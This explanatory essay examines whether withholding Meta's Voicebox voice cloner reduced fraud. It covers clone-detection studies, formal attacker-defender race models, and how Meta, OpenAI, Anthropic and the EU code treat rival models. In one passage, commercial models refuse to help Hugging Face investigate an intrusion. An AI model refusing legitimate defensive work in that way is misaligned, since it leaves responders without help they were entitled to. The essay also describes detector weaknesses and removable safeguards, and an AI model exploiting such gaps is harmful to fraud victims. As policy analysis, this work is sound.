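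Easy access to voice clones matters more because, by 2025, they often fooled people. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested clones made with ElevenLabs' software. When listeners heard a clone and a recording of the real speaker, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. When they had to decide whether a single voice was real, they recognised clones as artificial only about 60% of the time.

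Lavan and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, asked people to judge 80 voices, half of them artificial. Listeners judged 58% of cloned voices to be human, compared with 62% of real voices and 41% of artificial voices that did not copy a particular person. With equal numbers of clones and real voices, those rates would give 52% correct answers, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

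Neither experiment reproduced a scam. The listeners were judging strangers' voices, and a parent knows a child's voice much better. But the listeners were calm and knew that some of the voices were fake, whereas Schildhorn was frightened and had no reason to expect a fake. A poor telephone line would also hide faults. The experiments are good evidence that a commercial clone can pass for a real person, but they don't show how often fraud would succeed.

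They do bear on how much Voicebox would have added to misuse. Once an ordinary paid service produces clones that listeners can hardly distinguish from real speech, a better model cannot deceive many more people. This reasoning applies to 2025 but is less certain for 2023, when ElevenLabs was new and had published no scores that could be compared with Voicebox's.

### Meta's detector for Voicebox speech

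Meta offered a second form of protection when it announced Voicebox. Le and colleagues built a classifier that sorts recordings into real and generated speech. They described it as highly effective, but the evidence for that is narrower than the description suggests.

Meta's researchers trained a classifier to detect speech generated by Voicebox, using about 100 hours of English audiobooks and matching clips in which Voicebox had regenerated 30%, 50% or 90% of the speech sounds. When they tested it on LibriSpeech, another set of audiobook recordings, it distinguished Voicebox's output from the original recordings with 100% accuracy.

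Le and colleagues explained that the classifier probably did so well because it recognised traces left by Voicebox's vocoder, HiFi-GAN, rather than anything peculiar to Voicebox. It could also easily pick out real speech that had only been passed through HiFi-GAN.

A harder test removed that clue by passing the real recordings through the vocoder as well:

| Share of speech Voicebox generated | Accuracy | Generated clips caught | Real clips wrongly flagged |
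|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70.4% | 68.0% | About 27% |
| 50% | 80.9% | 83.1% | About 21% |
| 90% | 90.7% | 94.2% | About 13% |

The last column follows from the published scores if the test contained equal numbers of real and generated clips. Le and colleagues attributed the weaker results on partly generated clips to their method, which averaged the classifier's outputs over a whole recording and so reduced the effect of short stretches of fake speech. The 90% row is the most relevant to telephone fraud, where the whole message is usually generated.

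Even the error rates in that row would cause trouble in practice. If a bank received 100,000 calls, 100 of them fake, and the classifier performed as it did in the harder test, it would catch 94 of the fakes but also flag about 12,700 calls from genuine customers.

Meta also tested the classifier only on speech from Voicebox, so the results don't show whether it could recognise speech from ElevenLabs, XTTS or F5-TTS, which may leave different traces. VALL-E, for example, does not use HiFi-GAN. The test did not include telephone compression, background noise or attempts by fraudsters to avoid detection. Because Meta kept Voicebox private, criminals didn't have the model whose speech the classifier was designed to detect. The classifier would have been more useful if Meta had released Voicebox or somebody had leaked it.

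### What detectors gain from open models

Detectors of artificial speech often fail on voices unlike those in their training data. Müller, Czempin and colleagues trained 12 types of detector on a standard collection of artificial speech, then tested them on fake online clips of politicians and celebrities (*Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, 2022). Some detectors' error rates rose by as much as 1,000%.

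Training detectors on more varied artificial voices seems to help, and open models make such voices easy to produce. In 2024 Müller and colleagues used more than 50 text-to-speech models to build *MLAAD*, a collection of artificial speech in 23 languages. Detectors trained on it generally did better than those trained on two comparable collections. Compared with detectors trained on the older standard collection, they did better on four of eight test sets and worse on the other four. This suggests that new models add something the older data lacks, but that no single collection is enough.

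Withholding a model can therefore make its speech harder for outsiders to detect, but a company can avoid this without releasing the weights. ElevenLabs has a partnership with the detection company Reality Defender that is meant to expand Reality Defender's training data. Meta could have published thousands of hours of Voicebox speech without releasing the model. Weights would still give researchers more freedom, since they could generate other languages and accents or alter the model as a criminal might. It's unknown how much this would improve detection, because nobody seems to have compared detectors trained with access to a model's weights to those trained only on its speech.

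Withholding a voice model also deprives legitimate users of its benefits. Le and colleagues expected a model like Voicebox could restore the voices of people who had lost them to disease or surgery and let people speak other languages in their own voice. Hosted services have provided some of these benefits. In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress with a degenerative brain disease, addressed the House of Representatives using a clone of her former voice that ElevenLabs had made.

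Researchers and developers benefit most clearly from open voice models. They have already improved F5-TTS, and they can adapt open models to languages that companies neglect. Patients can also run an open model without sending recordings to a company. Nobody seems to have a good count of how many do, so the benefits of openness are about as poorly measured as the harms.

### What can be inferred without the missing comparison

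Microsoft and Meta withheld their voice models from everyone, so there is no country or group with access to use as a comparison. Comparing fraud before and after the announcements can't isolate the effect of withholding, because ElevenLabs opened to the public 18 days after Microsoft's VALL-E paper, open models kept improving, and reported fraud of nearly every kind was growing. A rise in voice-cloning fraud after January 2023 therefore doesn't show whether withholding prevented a great deal of fraud or none at all.

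Even without the missing comparison, it is clear that withholding did not postpone the start of voice-cloning misuse, because people were misusing ElevenLabs in January 2023, the month Microsoft announced VALL-E. At most, withholding postponed the arrival of a free, private cloner as good as Voicebox. F5-TTS filled that gap about 16 months after Voicebox was announced. Criminals willing to use a weaker cloner or a paid account did not have to wait.

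The effect on the amount of fraud is unknown, but price probably did not hold criminals back, since Carpenter cloned the president's voice for $1. A scammer also needs a recording of the right person, the victim's telephone number and a way to collect the money, none of which Voicebox would have supplied. If a release would have increased fraud, it would more likely have done so by letting criminals work without an operator watching them. That would have mattered most to groups making large numbers of calls, which are also the most able to set up an open model.

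Withholding Voicebox may have reduced fraud by keeping better clones from scammers, and this effect is the hardest to rule out. In 2023 Voicebox copied voices much more closely than YourTTS did, and some victims who recognised a crude clone as fake might have believed a better one. But no study has measured how many more people pay a scammer when a clone improves by that much. By 2025 listeners judged commercial clones to be real people about as often as they judged real people to be real, so any advantage Voicebox would have given a fraudster had probably become small.

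## Calculating what a delay is worth

Nobody can observe how much fraud a release of Voicebox would have caused, so any estimate of the delay's value must rely on reasoning about who would have gained the capability, how soon, and what they would have done with it. Researchers have debated how to make such estimates since at least 2019, and two groups of formal results from 2026 quantify the value of delay using mostly assumed numbers.

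### What attackers would have had anyway

A release does little extra harm if attackers would soon have gained the same knowledge anyway, for example by working it out themselves or learning it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) call this counterfactual possession in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*.

Attackers must also be able to use what a developer releases. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that a release most helps people who have enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to produce it. Source code is most useful to people with modest skills, because experts can write their own from the research paper. Weights are most useful to people who cannot afford the training. Meta's decision to withhold Voicebox's code and weights mainly affected people who could run a program but not build one. That group probably did not include state intelligence agencies.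 But Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a developer should consider all likely wrongdoers, not just the most capable.

The same reasoning applies to defenders, who gain from a release only if a good defence exists and they can distribute it easily. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Voice fraud exploits our habit of recognising people by voice, which is useful and very hard to change. Even a good detector would have to listen in on calls. Publishing a voice cloner therefore probably helps defenders less than publishing a software flaw does.

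Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a fuller method for estimating marginal risk. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat and the people behind it.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Examine how well existing defences work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
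6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The result depends heavily on what the release is compared with. A Voicebox release in June 2023 would have looked dangerous compared with a world without voice cloning. It would have added better clones compared with the open model YourTTS. ElevenLabs was already selling a cloning service, and compared with that, the release would mainly have let people clone voices without an operator seeing what they did. Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that a hosted service is safe, since its safeguards may fail too.

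They checked seven published misuse studies against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. One of these, on voice-cloning scams, was *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019). It identified the threat and stated its assumptions clearly but only partly covered the other four steps. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it does not establish that open models would make it worse.

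Assessing marginal risk one release at a time can also hide a large cumulative increase. If ten successive releases each raise fraud by 5% over the level before, each increase looks minor, but together they raise it by 63%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" problem and recommends setting a tolerable level of risk in advance. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method also does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

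### A delay as time to adapt

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that dangerous capabilities will spread and asks what people should do before then. The most advanced model is always expensive to build, but the cost of reproducing a given level of ability falls quickly. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training an image recognition model to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Anyone trying to keep a given ability from everyone would therefore have to monitor a growing number of people, with declining success.

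Toner proposes treating the gap as an "adaptation buffer" that starts when experts can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do and ends when the capability is widely available. Withholding a model lengthens the buffer by delaying its end, while better forecasting makes it start earlier. Toner therefore considers a lag of months or years valuable, but rejects attempts to stop the spread permanently.

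Many of the preparations do not need AI. Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning for recovery after a major attack. For voice cloning, banks could stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and telephone companies could make it harder to fake a caller's number. Ovadya and Whittlestone pointed out in 2019 that faking a relative's number was easy in the United States, which made cloned voices more useful to scammers.

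That warning came almost four years before Meta announced Voicebox. If we measure from a reasonable forecast, the buffer for voice fraud was much longer than the 16 months that open models took to match Voicebox. Yet in 2025 most of the commercial cloning services that Consumer Reports tested still had consent checks that were easy to bypass. The companies had made little use of the time they had, so a longer buffer would not necessarily have led to better checks.

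Other researchers also favour adaptation, with differing confidence. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers appear, so societies should also reduce the harm that a given amount of spread causes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly argues for using a "narrow window" while threats remain limited, but treats preparation as an addition to governance, not a replacement for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Toner concedes that the buffer could be too short, especially if several new threats arrive at once.

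### A race between attackers and defenders

Commey models the problem as a race to find a substitute for the withheld capability. Determined attackers, such as states and organised criminals, try every available route. Defenders search too, but often have fewer routes. Casual misusers hardly search and act only when a tool is easy to get. Because their chance of finding a substitute is close to zero, Commey leaves them out of the race and treats their misuse as a continuing harm that grows when a developer releases a model openly.

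In this model, attackers obtain a substitute at a constant rate of λ (lambda) per year, so those who still have nothing are as likely to succeed next month as they were last month. Their average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that they still have no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If there are several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. For example, if attackers would wait 16 months on average for an open model (λ = 0.75) and four years for a leak (λ = 0.25), the combined rate is 1 per year and the average wait is one year.

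Now suppose a developer gives its model to chosen defenders immediately and to everyone else later. Access alone protects nobody, because defenders still have to build something and put it into use. They gain a head start only if they finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The calculation needs two more symbols:

- μ (mu) is the yearly rate at which defenders finish, so they need 1/μ years on average.
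- τ (tau) is the length of the window, in years, before the public release.

The chance that defenders finish in a very short interval dt, t years after the start, is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that moment is e^(−λt). If the two sides work independently, multiplying these gives the chance of a head start that begins in that interval. Adding up all the intervals in the window gives the total:

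P = ∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) · e^(−λt) dt = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor, μ/(μ + λ), is the share of races that defenders would win if every race ran until one side finished. The second factor is the chance that one side finishes before the window closes. A longer window raises only the second factor, which cannot exceed 1. In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average, attackers need three months, and the window lasts one year. Defenders then have an 11% chance of a head start, and keeping the window open forever would barely raise it.

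### A worked example for voice cloning

Suppose that banks and telephone companies need two years on average to protect customers against a new voice cloner (μ = 0.5), and the developer withholds it for three years (τ = 3). These figures are assumptions, since nobody has measured how long such protection takes. If attackers wait 16 months on average for a substitute, roughly the time open models took to match Voicebox, then λ = 12/16 = 0.75 and:

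P = 0.5/1.25 × (1 − e^(−1.25 × 3)) = 0.4 × 0.976 ≈ 39%

A weaker standard for the substitute shortens the wait. If a paid service is good enough for the attackers, a wait of one month is a fair assumption, because ElevenLabs opened 18 days after Microsoft published VALL-E. Under that assumption, the chance of a head start falls to 4%.

| Attackers' average wait | λ | Chance that defenders finish first |
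|---|---|---|
| They never find a substitute | 0 | 78% |
| 16 months | 0.75 | 39% |
| 6 months | 2 | 20% |
| 1 month | 12 | 4% |

With a 16-month wait, defenders win 39% of the races, attackers win 59%, and in 2% neither side finishes within three years. Withholding the model permanently would raise the defenders' chance only to 40%. Halving the time defenders need, from two years to one, would raise it to 57%. On these assumptions, a developer would do far more good by helping defenders work faster than by extending the delay.

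The example fits Voicebox imperfectly, because Meta gave no outside defenders early access. The two years would have to be spent on work that does not require the model, such as replacing voice checks at banks. The formula also treats protection as a single event, but banks and telephone companies adopt it one at a time.

The constant rates matter as much as the averages. They imply a 6% chance that attackers obtain a substitute in the first month, which seems too high if someone has to build and train a new model. Keeping the same averages but fixing one or both times gives very different answers:

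| | Defenders take exactly two years | Defenders' time varies, averaging two years |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers wait exactly 16 months** | 0% | 49% |
| **Attackers' wait varies, averaging 16 months** | 22% | 39% |

If both times are fixed, defenders always lose, because 24 months is longer than 16. The 39% therefore depends on assuming that some defenders are quick and some attackers are slow.

### Why one lag does not establish a rate

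The 16-month lag for Voicebox converts to λ = 0.75, but this estimate is very uncertain because it comes from a single wait. Even if the real process worked exactly as the model assumes, a 16-month wait could easily occur when the average is much shorter or much longer. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about four months to more than 50 years. In the worked example, the chance of a head start could then be anywhere from 15% to 76%.

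Combining Voicebox with other cases would narrow the interval only if all the cases shared the same rate. That is implausible because training costs differed so much between models such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion.

The lag also ends at a different event from the one in the formula. It ends with a public release, but attackers may get something good enough earlier by another route. Commey therefore says that the rates cannot be determined from release dates, and lists six quantities that nobody has measured. These include the time attackers need, the time defenders need to put working protection in place, and the harm from people who would act only after an easy public release.

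The rate probably also changes over time. Pilz and colleagues describe an "access effect", in which falling training costs let more people reproduce a given level of performance each year. Assuming a constant rate would therefore overstate the danger soon after an announcement and understate it later.

The attackers' and defenders' searches are also linked, because an open model reaches both sides on the same day, but the basic model treats them as independent. Losing the race might therefore harm defenders less than the formula predicts, because they could use the same open model to finish their work.

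### Who gains most from a release

A release adds most to the people who would otherwise have waited longest. By some later date t, a group with acquisition rate λ would have found a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Releasing the model raises that probability to 1. If q is how useful the capability is to the group, the release adds:

ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for determined attackers and 0.70 for defenders. If the capability is equally useful to everyone (q = 1), a release would add the following after one year:

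| Group | λ | Capability added |
|---|---|---|
| Determined attackers | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Casual misusers | About 0 | About 1.00 |

Defenders gain more than determined attackers here, which supports a common argument for openness, but casual misusers gain the most, which supports a common argument against it. This order depends on the assumptions. Commey gives an example in which defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers, so a release gives attackers 3.7 times as much as it gives defenders. In another, attackers find substitutes faster but still gain more from a release because the capability is five times as useful to them.

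These gains do not determine whether a release is wise, because one unit of capability may do more damage when attackers use it than it prevents when defenders use it. Commey therefore compares four policies in a larger model that also includes casual misuse, lasting harm and the benefits of access. The policies are controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by open release, immediate open release with safeguards, and immediate open release with few restrictions.

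The values in this model are illustrative too. At Commey's starting values, early access for defenders was best, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of values. Release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and release with few restrictions in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right, and they change with the ranges of values tested. Controlled access was best 8% of the time with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones.

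Over the ranges Commey chose, the case for controlled access depended more on the amount of casual misuse than on how quickly determined attackers found substitutes. Controlled access came out ahead in 2.5% of the combinations with the least casual misuse and 38% of those with the most. It came out ahead in 25% of the combinations in which attackers found substitutes slowest and 13% of those in which they found them fastest.

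### Early access compared with total secrecy

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a similar race over software flaws. Attackers have to find a flaw and build an exploit. Defenders have to find the flaw, then write, test and release a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. Attackers can also study a new patch to work out which flaw it repairs.

A better AI model raises each side's weekly chance of completing a step. Landolt and colleagues estimate, for example, that someone using Claude Mythos Preview has a 31% chance of finding a given flaw in a week, so the search takes about 3.2 weeks on average. Adding up the average times for each step, and leaving out attackers who copy from patches, shows why it matters who has the new model:

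| Who has Mythos Preview | Attackers have an exploit | Defenders send out a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides use Claude Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Defenders finish before attackers only when they alone have the new model; if both sides have it or neither does, attackers finish first. In the researchers' full model, the best policy for Mythos Preview was to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access, which reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. Some period of early access was best in 80% to 95% of random variations on the estimates, depending on which pair of AI models the researchers compared.

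These numbers rest on weak evidence, however. Landolt and colleagues got the weekly chances by asking a language model to play five different security experts and estimate them from test results. They also had to choose the cost of delay themselves. More importantly, attackers in their model cannot get a substitute from anyone else during the window. In reality, the open model GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview after about 143 days, within the recommended 168-day window.

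The general point about secrecy is more persuasive than the 24-week figure. Withholding a model from everyone stops attackers from using it but gives defenders no advantage. Meta's treatment of Voicebox was closer to total secrecy than to early access, so it could improve safety only by postponing misuse or by allowing time for preparations that did not require the model.

### Whether a replacement makes withholding pointless

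Open models eventually replaced most of the capabilities that developers withheld, but a temporary delay can still be worthwhile. Suppose that releasing a voice cloner would have added $1 million of fraud a month. Withholding it until an equally good open model appeared 16 months later would have prevented $16 million of fraud, even if no defender had used the time. Some criminals might make up for the delay later, but victims would still have kept their money for longer. The delay would have been worth almost nothing if a weaker cloner already met the criminals' needs.

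A replacement that satisfies experts may also do nothing for casual misusers. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe several steps between a new capability and lasting harm. A malicious person has to hear about the capability, turn it into a usable tool and find it worthwhile. Software that anyone can run mostly helps people with few skills or weak motives. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expressions in a video, had existed for three years by 2019 without leading to an easy-to-use product. Its developers had not shared their code, so a casual misuser could not have rebuilt the method, though an expert perhaps could have.

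This argument is weaker for voice cloning, because ElevenLabs gave casual misusers an easy tool before Meta announced Voicebox. It is also weaker for the largest language models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that these models are so hard to run that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Withholding should do most to stop casual misuse when a model is small enough to run at home and no easy-to-use service offers the same capability.

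Waiting also preserves a choice, because a developer can release a private model later but cannot undo a release. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an "access ratchet". Suppose a release has a 90% chance of doing 5 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Releasing immediately has an expected value of −5.5. Now suppose that waiting a year would reduce the benefit by 1 unit but reveal which outcome to expect. The developer could then release the model only if it proved safe. The expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which is better than releasing immediately or never releasing.

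That advantage disappears if somebody else releases an equally dangerous model during the year, because the harm then happens anyway. It also disappears if the developer learns nothing while it waits, although OpenAI did learn from its staged release of GPT-2.

Shevlane and Dafoe object to the argument that someone else will publish anyway. If ten laboratories can each build a dangerous model, each can argue that its restraint would achieve nothing because the other nine could still publish. All ten might then publish something none of them wanted made public. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They would also exclude the argument that a publication adds little to existing work, so their approach conflicts with judging each release by its marginal risk.

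Both approaches are useful. An estimate of what Meta's decision achieved has to account for the voice-cloning tools that already existed, since withholding Voicebox did not remove them. But a general rule for developers should not treat everyone else's behaviour as fixed, because the lag partly depends on it. For example, several groups that could have published copies of GPT-2 chose to hold back.

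### What withholding can cost

Withholding a model also keeps it from people who would use it for protection. Commey considers a hostile state that already has an adequate substitute. Keeping the model private no longer reduces what that state can do, but it still deprives defenders of a tool. In that case, withholding is justified only if the casual misuse and lasting harm it prevents outweigh the lost protection and other benefits.

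Hosted access does not always solve this problem, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it investigate the July 2026 intrusion. Commey suggests that critical organisations keep an approved model of their own for emergencies, or that providers set up a monitored emergency mode for identified responders. Either could help defenders without a general release of the weights, but only if their organisations had made arrangements in advance.

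Announcing a withheld model can also shorten the delay, as publicity did for GPT-3. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "attention hazard" for research that draws bad actors' attention to an idea, such as using cloned voices for fraud. In the voice example, if attackers would have waited two years on average had the developer said nothing (λ = 0.5), and the announcement cut this to 16 months, the defenders' chance of finishing first would fall from 48% to 39%.

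But silence would deprive defenders of a warning. If the announcement cut the time they needed from four years (μ = 0.25) to two, their chance would rise from 30% to 39%, even though the attackers would also move faster. Ovadya and Whittlestone recognise that publicity can alert criminals, but that telephone companies may not invest in protection until the public is worried. A developer could reduce this conflict by warning banks and telephone companies privately before publishing anything, although the news might leak.

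## How developers' safety rules treat models that are already available

Kyutai published a small voice cloner partly because existing systems could already clone voices about as well. Several large developers have written similar comparisons into their safety policies, so a rival's model can affect what they allow themselves to release. The size of this effect depends on what each developer counts as already available.

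### Meta's test before and after April 2026

In its first Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, its term for a specific way somebody might cause a catastrophe. If so, Meta would stop developing the model unless it could reduce the risk. If a model gave "significant uplift" towards a scenario without enabling it, Meta would not release the model until it had reduced the risk.

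The word "uniquely" made it unclear whether a model would still meet the test if another model could enable the same harm, a question that Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* raised. On the loosest reading, only the first developer to build a dangerous model would reach the top level. The rule on significant uplift did not require uniqueness, but Meta did not specify whether its baseline for measuring uplift would include rival models. Meta considered the science too weak for exact thresholds and left the final judgement to senior managers.

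Meta replaced this test on 7 April 2026. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the main test is whether a model could "substantially contribute to" a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being "a material factor" in the outcome. A model can be a material factor even if similar models exist. "Uniquely enable" remains only as one of two ways for a model to reach the critical level.

Meta also changed how it chooses which catastrophes to cover. Both versions include only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that people cannot already bring about. In 2025 Meta compared these outcomes with what "existing tools and resources" allowed, which could include other companies' AI. The 2026 version adds "without access to general-purpose AI", so a catastrophe stays on Meta's list even after a rival's model has made it possible.

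Meta's hacking tests have fixed pass marks too. If a model solves fewer than 75% of the simple challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta gives it the lowest risk rating. Meta gives harder tests to models that do better, and would rate a model high risk if it broke into a realistic company network without setting off an alarm. The release of GLM-5.3 did not change these marks.

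Rival models can still influence Meta's decisions. Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar ones, including other companies' models, and considers reported incidents involving them. It may also run uplift studies, which compare people using the new model with a control group that can use existing AI models. A good open model would help the control group, so the new model would appear to add less. Meta does not explain how to reconcile this comparison with a list of catastrophes based on the assumption of no general-purpose AI.

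The new version sounds more permissive in one respect, because Meta changed "stop" and "do not release" to "develop with mitigations" and "deploy with mitigations". The practical difference may be small, since the old version also let Meta continue once it had reduced the risk enough.

### OpenAI's rule about less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer produces, without comparable safeguards, a model with a capability that could cause "severe harm". OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

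OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain "more protective than the other AI developer", and it must publish information supporting that claim.

The clause applies to models a rival has developed as well as those it has released, though a shorter summary by OpenAI mentions only releases. The clause does not distinguish between closed and open-weight models.

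Some developers already have weaker safeguards. The open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it in tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its developer, Z.ai, had published no safety framework for the model. OpenAI would still have to show that GLM-5.2 had one of the dangerous capabilities covered by the clause.

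If the rival's model is open, users can strip its safeguards, so almost any monitoring or refusal of dangerous requests would make a hosted service more protective. The condition about overall risk is therefore harder to meet. OpenAI could argue that relaxing its safeguards adds little risk when people can download an equally capable model, but this argument would be weaker if its own service were much easier to use.

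The clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective is meant to prevent a "race to the bottom on safety". Two companies with the same rule could not repeatedly undercut each other, because only the stricter company could use the clause, and it would have to remain stricter. But a third company without the rule could keep lowering its safeguards, which would let the other two lower theirs.

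OpenAI may soon change the wording. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still cited the framework when it rated Astra as the company's first model with critical hacking ability.

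### Anthropic's policy and the EU code

Anthropic included a looser clause in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to remain more protective than the other developer.

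Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026. The new version separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks all developers should do.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, a developer can skip some required checks, such as hiring outside evaluators, if it shows that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model.

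A developer can use an available model as a reference only if it has good reason to consider that model's risks acceptable and knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. A dangerous model therefore does not qualify just because it is available. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on the relevant tests of dangerous abilities. Developers rarely know enough about a rival's closed service to use it as a reference, so the rule mainly helps them with updates to their own models. An open model could qualify if its developer had documented it well.

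OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the EU code and a California law. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

| Rules | Evidence about the other model | Who decides | Closed or open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | No set standard | Senior managers | Not specified |
| Meta, 2026 | Meta's tests of comparable models | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Both |
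| OpenAI, 2025 | Rigorous confirmation of a dangerous capability without comparable safeguards | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Both |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | No set standard | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified |
| EU code, July 2025 | Test results and detailed knowledge of the model | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Both in principle, but rarely a rival's closed service |

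### Applying the rules to a voice-cloning component

Suppose a company has published a large model that can write text and speak in preset voices, but has withheld the encoder, which would let users clone a real person's voice from a recording. The company is now deciding whether to publish the encoder.

Most of these rules would not restrict the encoder, whether or not an open equivalent existed. All the AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 were less than 1% of the financial damage OpenAI counts as severe. Anthropic's 2024 thresholds concerned weapons and automated AI research. The safety chapter of the EU code covers only the most capable general-purpose models, which excludes an ordinary voice cloner. It would apply to the encoder only if the whole model were powerful enough.

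Meta's 2026 framework is more likely to apply because its list of catastrophes includes large-scale fraud and mentions impersonation. But it would exclude most voice cloners, since it covers only general-purpose models that either took at least 10²⁶ operations to train or are unusually capable in one of the listed areas of risk. Suppose the company follows Meta's rules, its model is covered, and testers posing as relatives in a trial deceive 10% of volunteers with the preset voices and 32% with the encoder.

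If no open equivalent exists, the encoder adds 22 percentage points. The company might well conclude that the encoder could contribute substantially to large-scale fraud, and would then need safeguards that still work after publication. A consent check would not be enough, because users could delete it. The company could offer cloning through a hosted service, but would struggle to justify releasing the encoder.

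Now suppose that testers using an existing open cloner deceive 30% of volunteers. The encoder then adds only two percentage points compared with the cloner that is already available, but 22 points compared with the preset voices. The answer depends on which comparison the company uses.

Meta's method for assessing fraud probably favours release in this second case. Meta identifies the largest obstacles that scammers face and assesses whether AI could remove them. If good voice clones are already free, a new cloner does not remove an important obstacle. Meta's examples of worrying abilities are laundering money automatically and running tens of thousands of fake accounts, neither of which requires cloned voices.

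OpenAI's clause would lead to a different result if the fraud were large enough to count as severe. The company would need its usual level of protection unless a rival had a model without comparable safeguards. In that case, it could relax its safeguards but would still have to be more protective than the rival. A hosted cloner with consent checks could meet that condition, but freely downloadable weights with removable safeguards probably could not, so one open model would not automatically justify releasing another.

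### How each release can lower the standard

Comparing each new model with the latest open one leads to the "boiling frog" problem, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose developers may publish any voice cloner that would raise fraud by less than 10%. If the increase is measured from the current level of fraud, they could keep releasing cloners that each add 9%. If it is measured from the original level, they could not release the second one, because it would bring the total increase to about 19%.

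A developer can also choose a comparison that favors release. An open voice cloner that matches a withheld model in English might be much worse in Polish, or too slow for a live telephone call. If the developer treats the two as equivalent for every purpose, the release could add more risk than the comparison suggests. Even a developer acting in good faith might reach a different decision with a different test, as Kyutai's scores showed.

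Gradual improvements in quality are probably less dangerous for voice cloning than for hacking, because commercial clones already sounded about as real as human voices by 2025. Hacking models, by contrast, can keep improving by becoming able to attack better-defended targets. Cheaper or faster voice cloning could still help scammers make more calls.

### Ways to limit the total risk

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model would help a novice compared with tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, new releases don't change the comparison. Meta leaves general-purpose AI out of its "net new" test, which has a similar effect.

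However, a fixed baseline becomes less realistic as technology improves. A new voice cloner might look dangerous compared with the tools of 2021 even if people could already download ten equally good ones. Keeping it private would deprive legitimate users of it while barely hindering criminals. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by using fixed baselines for some decisions about which models need safeguards, then considering other companies' models when deciding whether those safeguards are sufficient. This is better than comparing models only with the latest ones, because a capability can remain on the list of serious dangers after it becomes common.

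Regulators could instead limit the total risk from all releases. In the voice example, they might allow fraud to rise 50% above its original level. Four releases that each raised fraud by 9% would increase it by about 41% in total, so a fifth would exceed the limit. The fifth developer would have to withhold a model no more harmful than the previous four, and might reasonably object that its competitors had used up the allowance. Regulators would also need to know how much fraud each model caused, which they cannot determine from current crime figures. OpenAI's condition about "overall risk" does not solve the problem, because each change in a series could be too small to increase risk meaningfully on its own.

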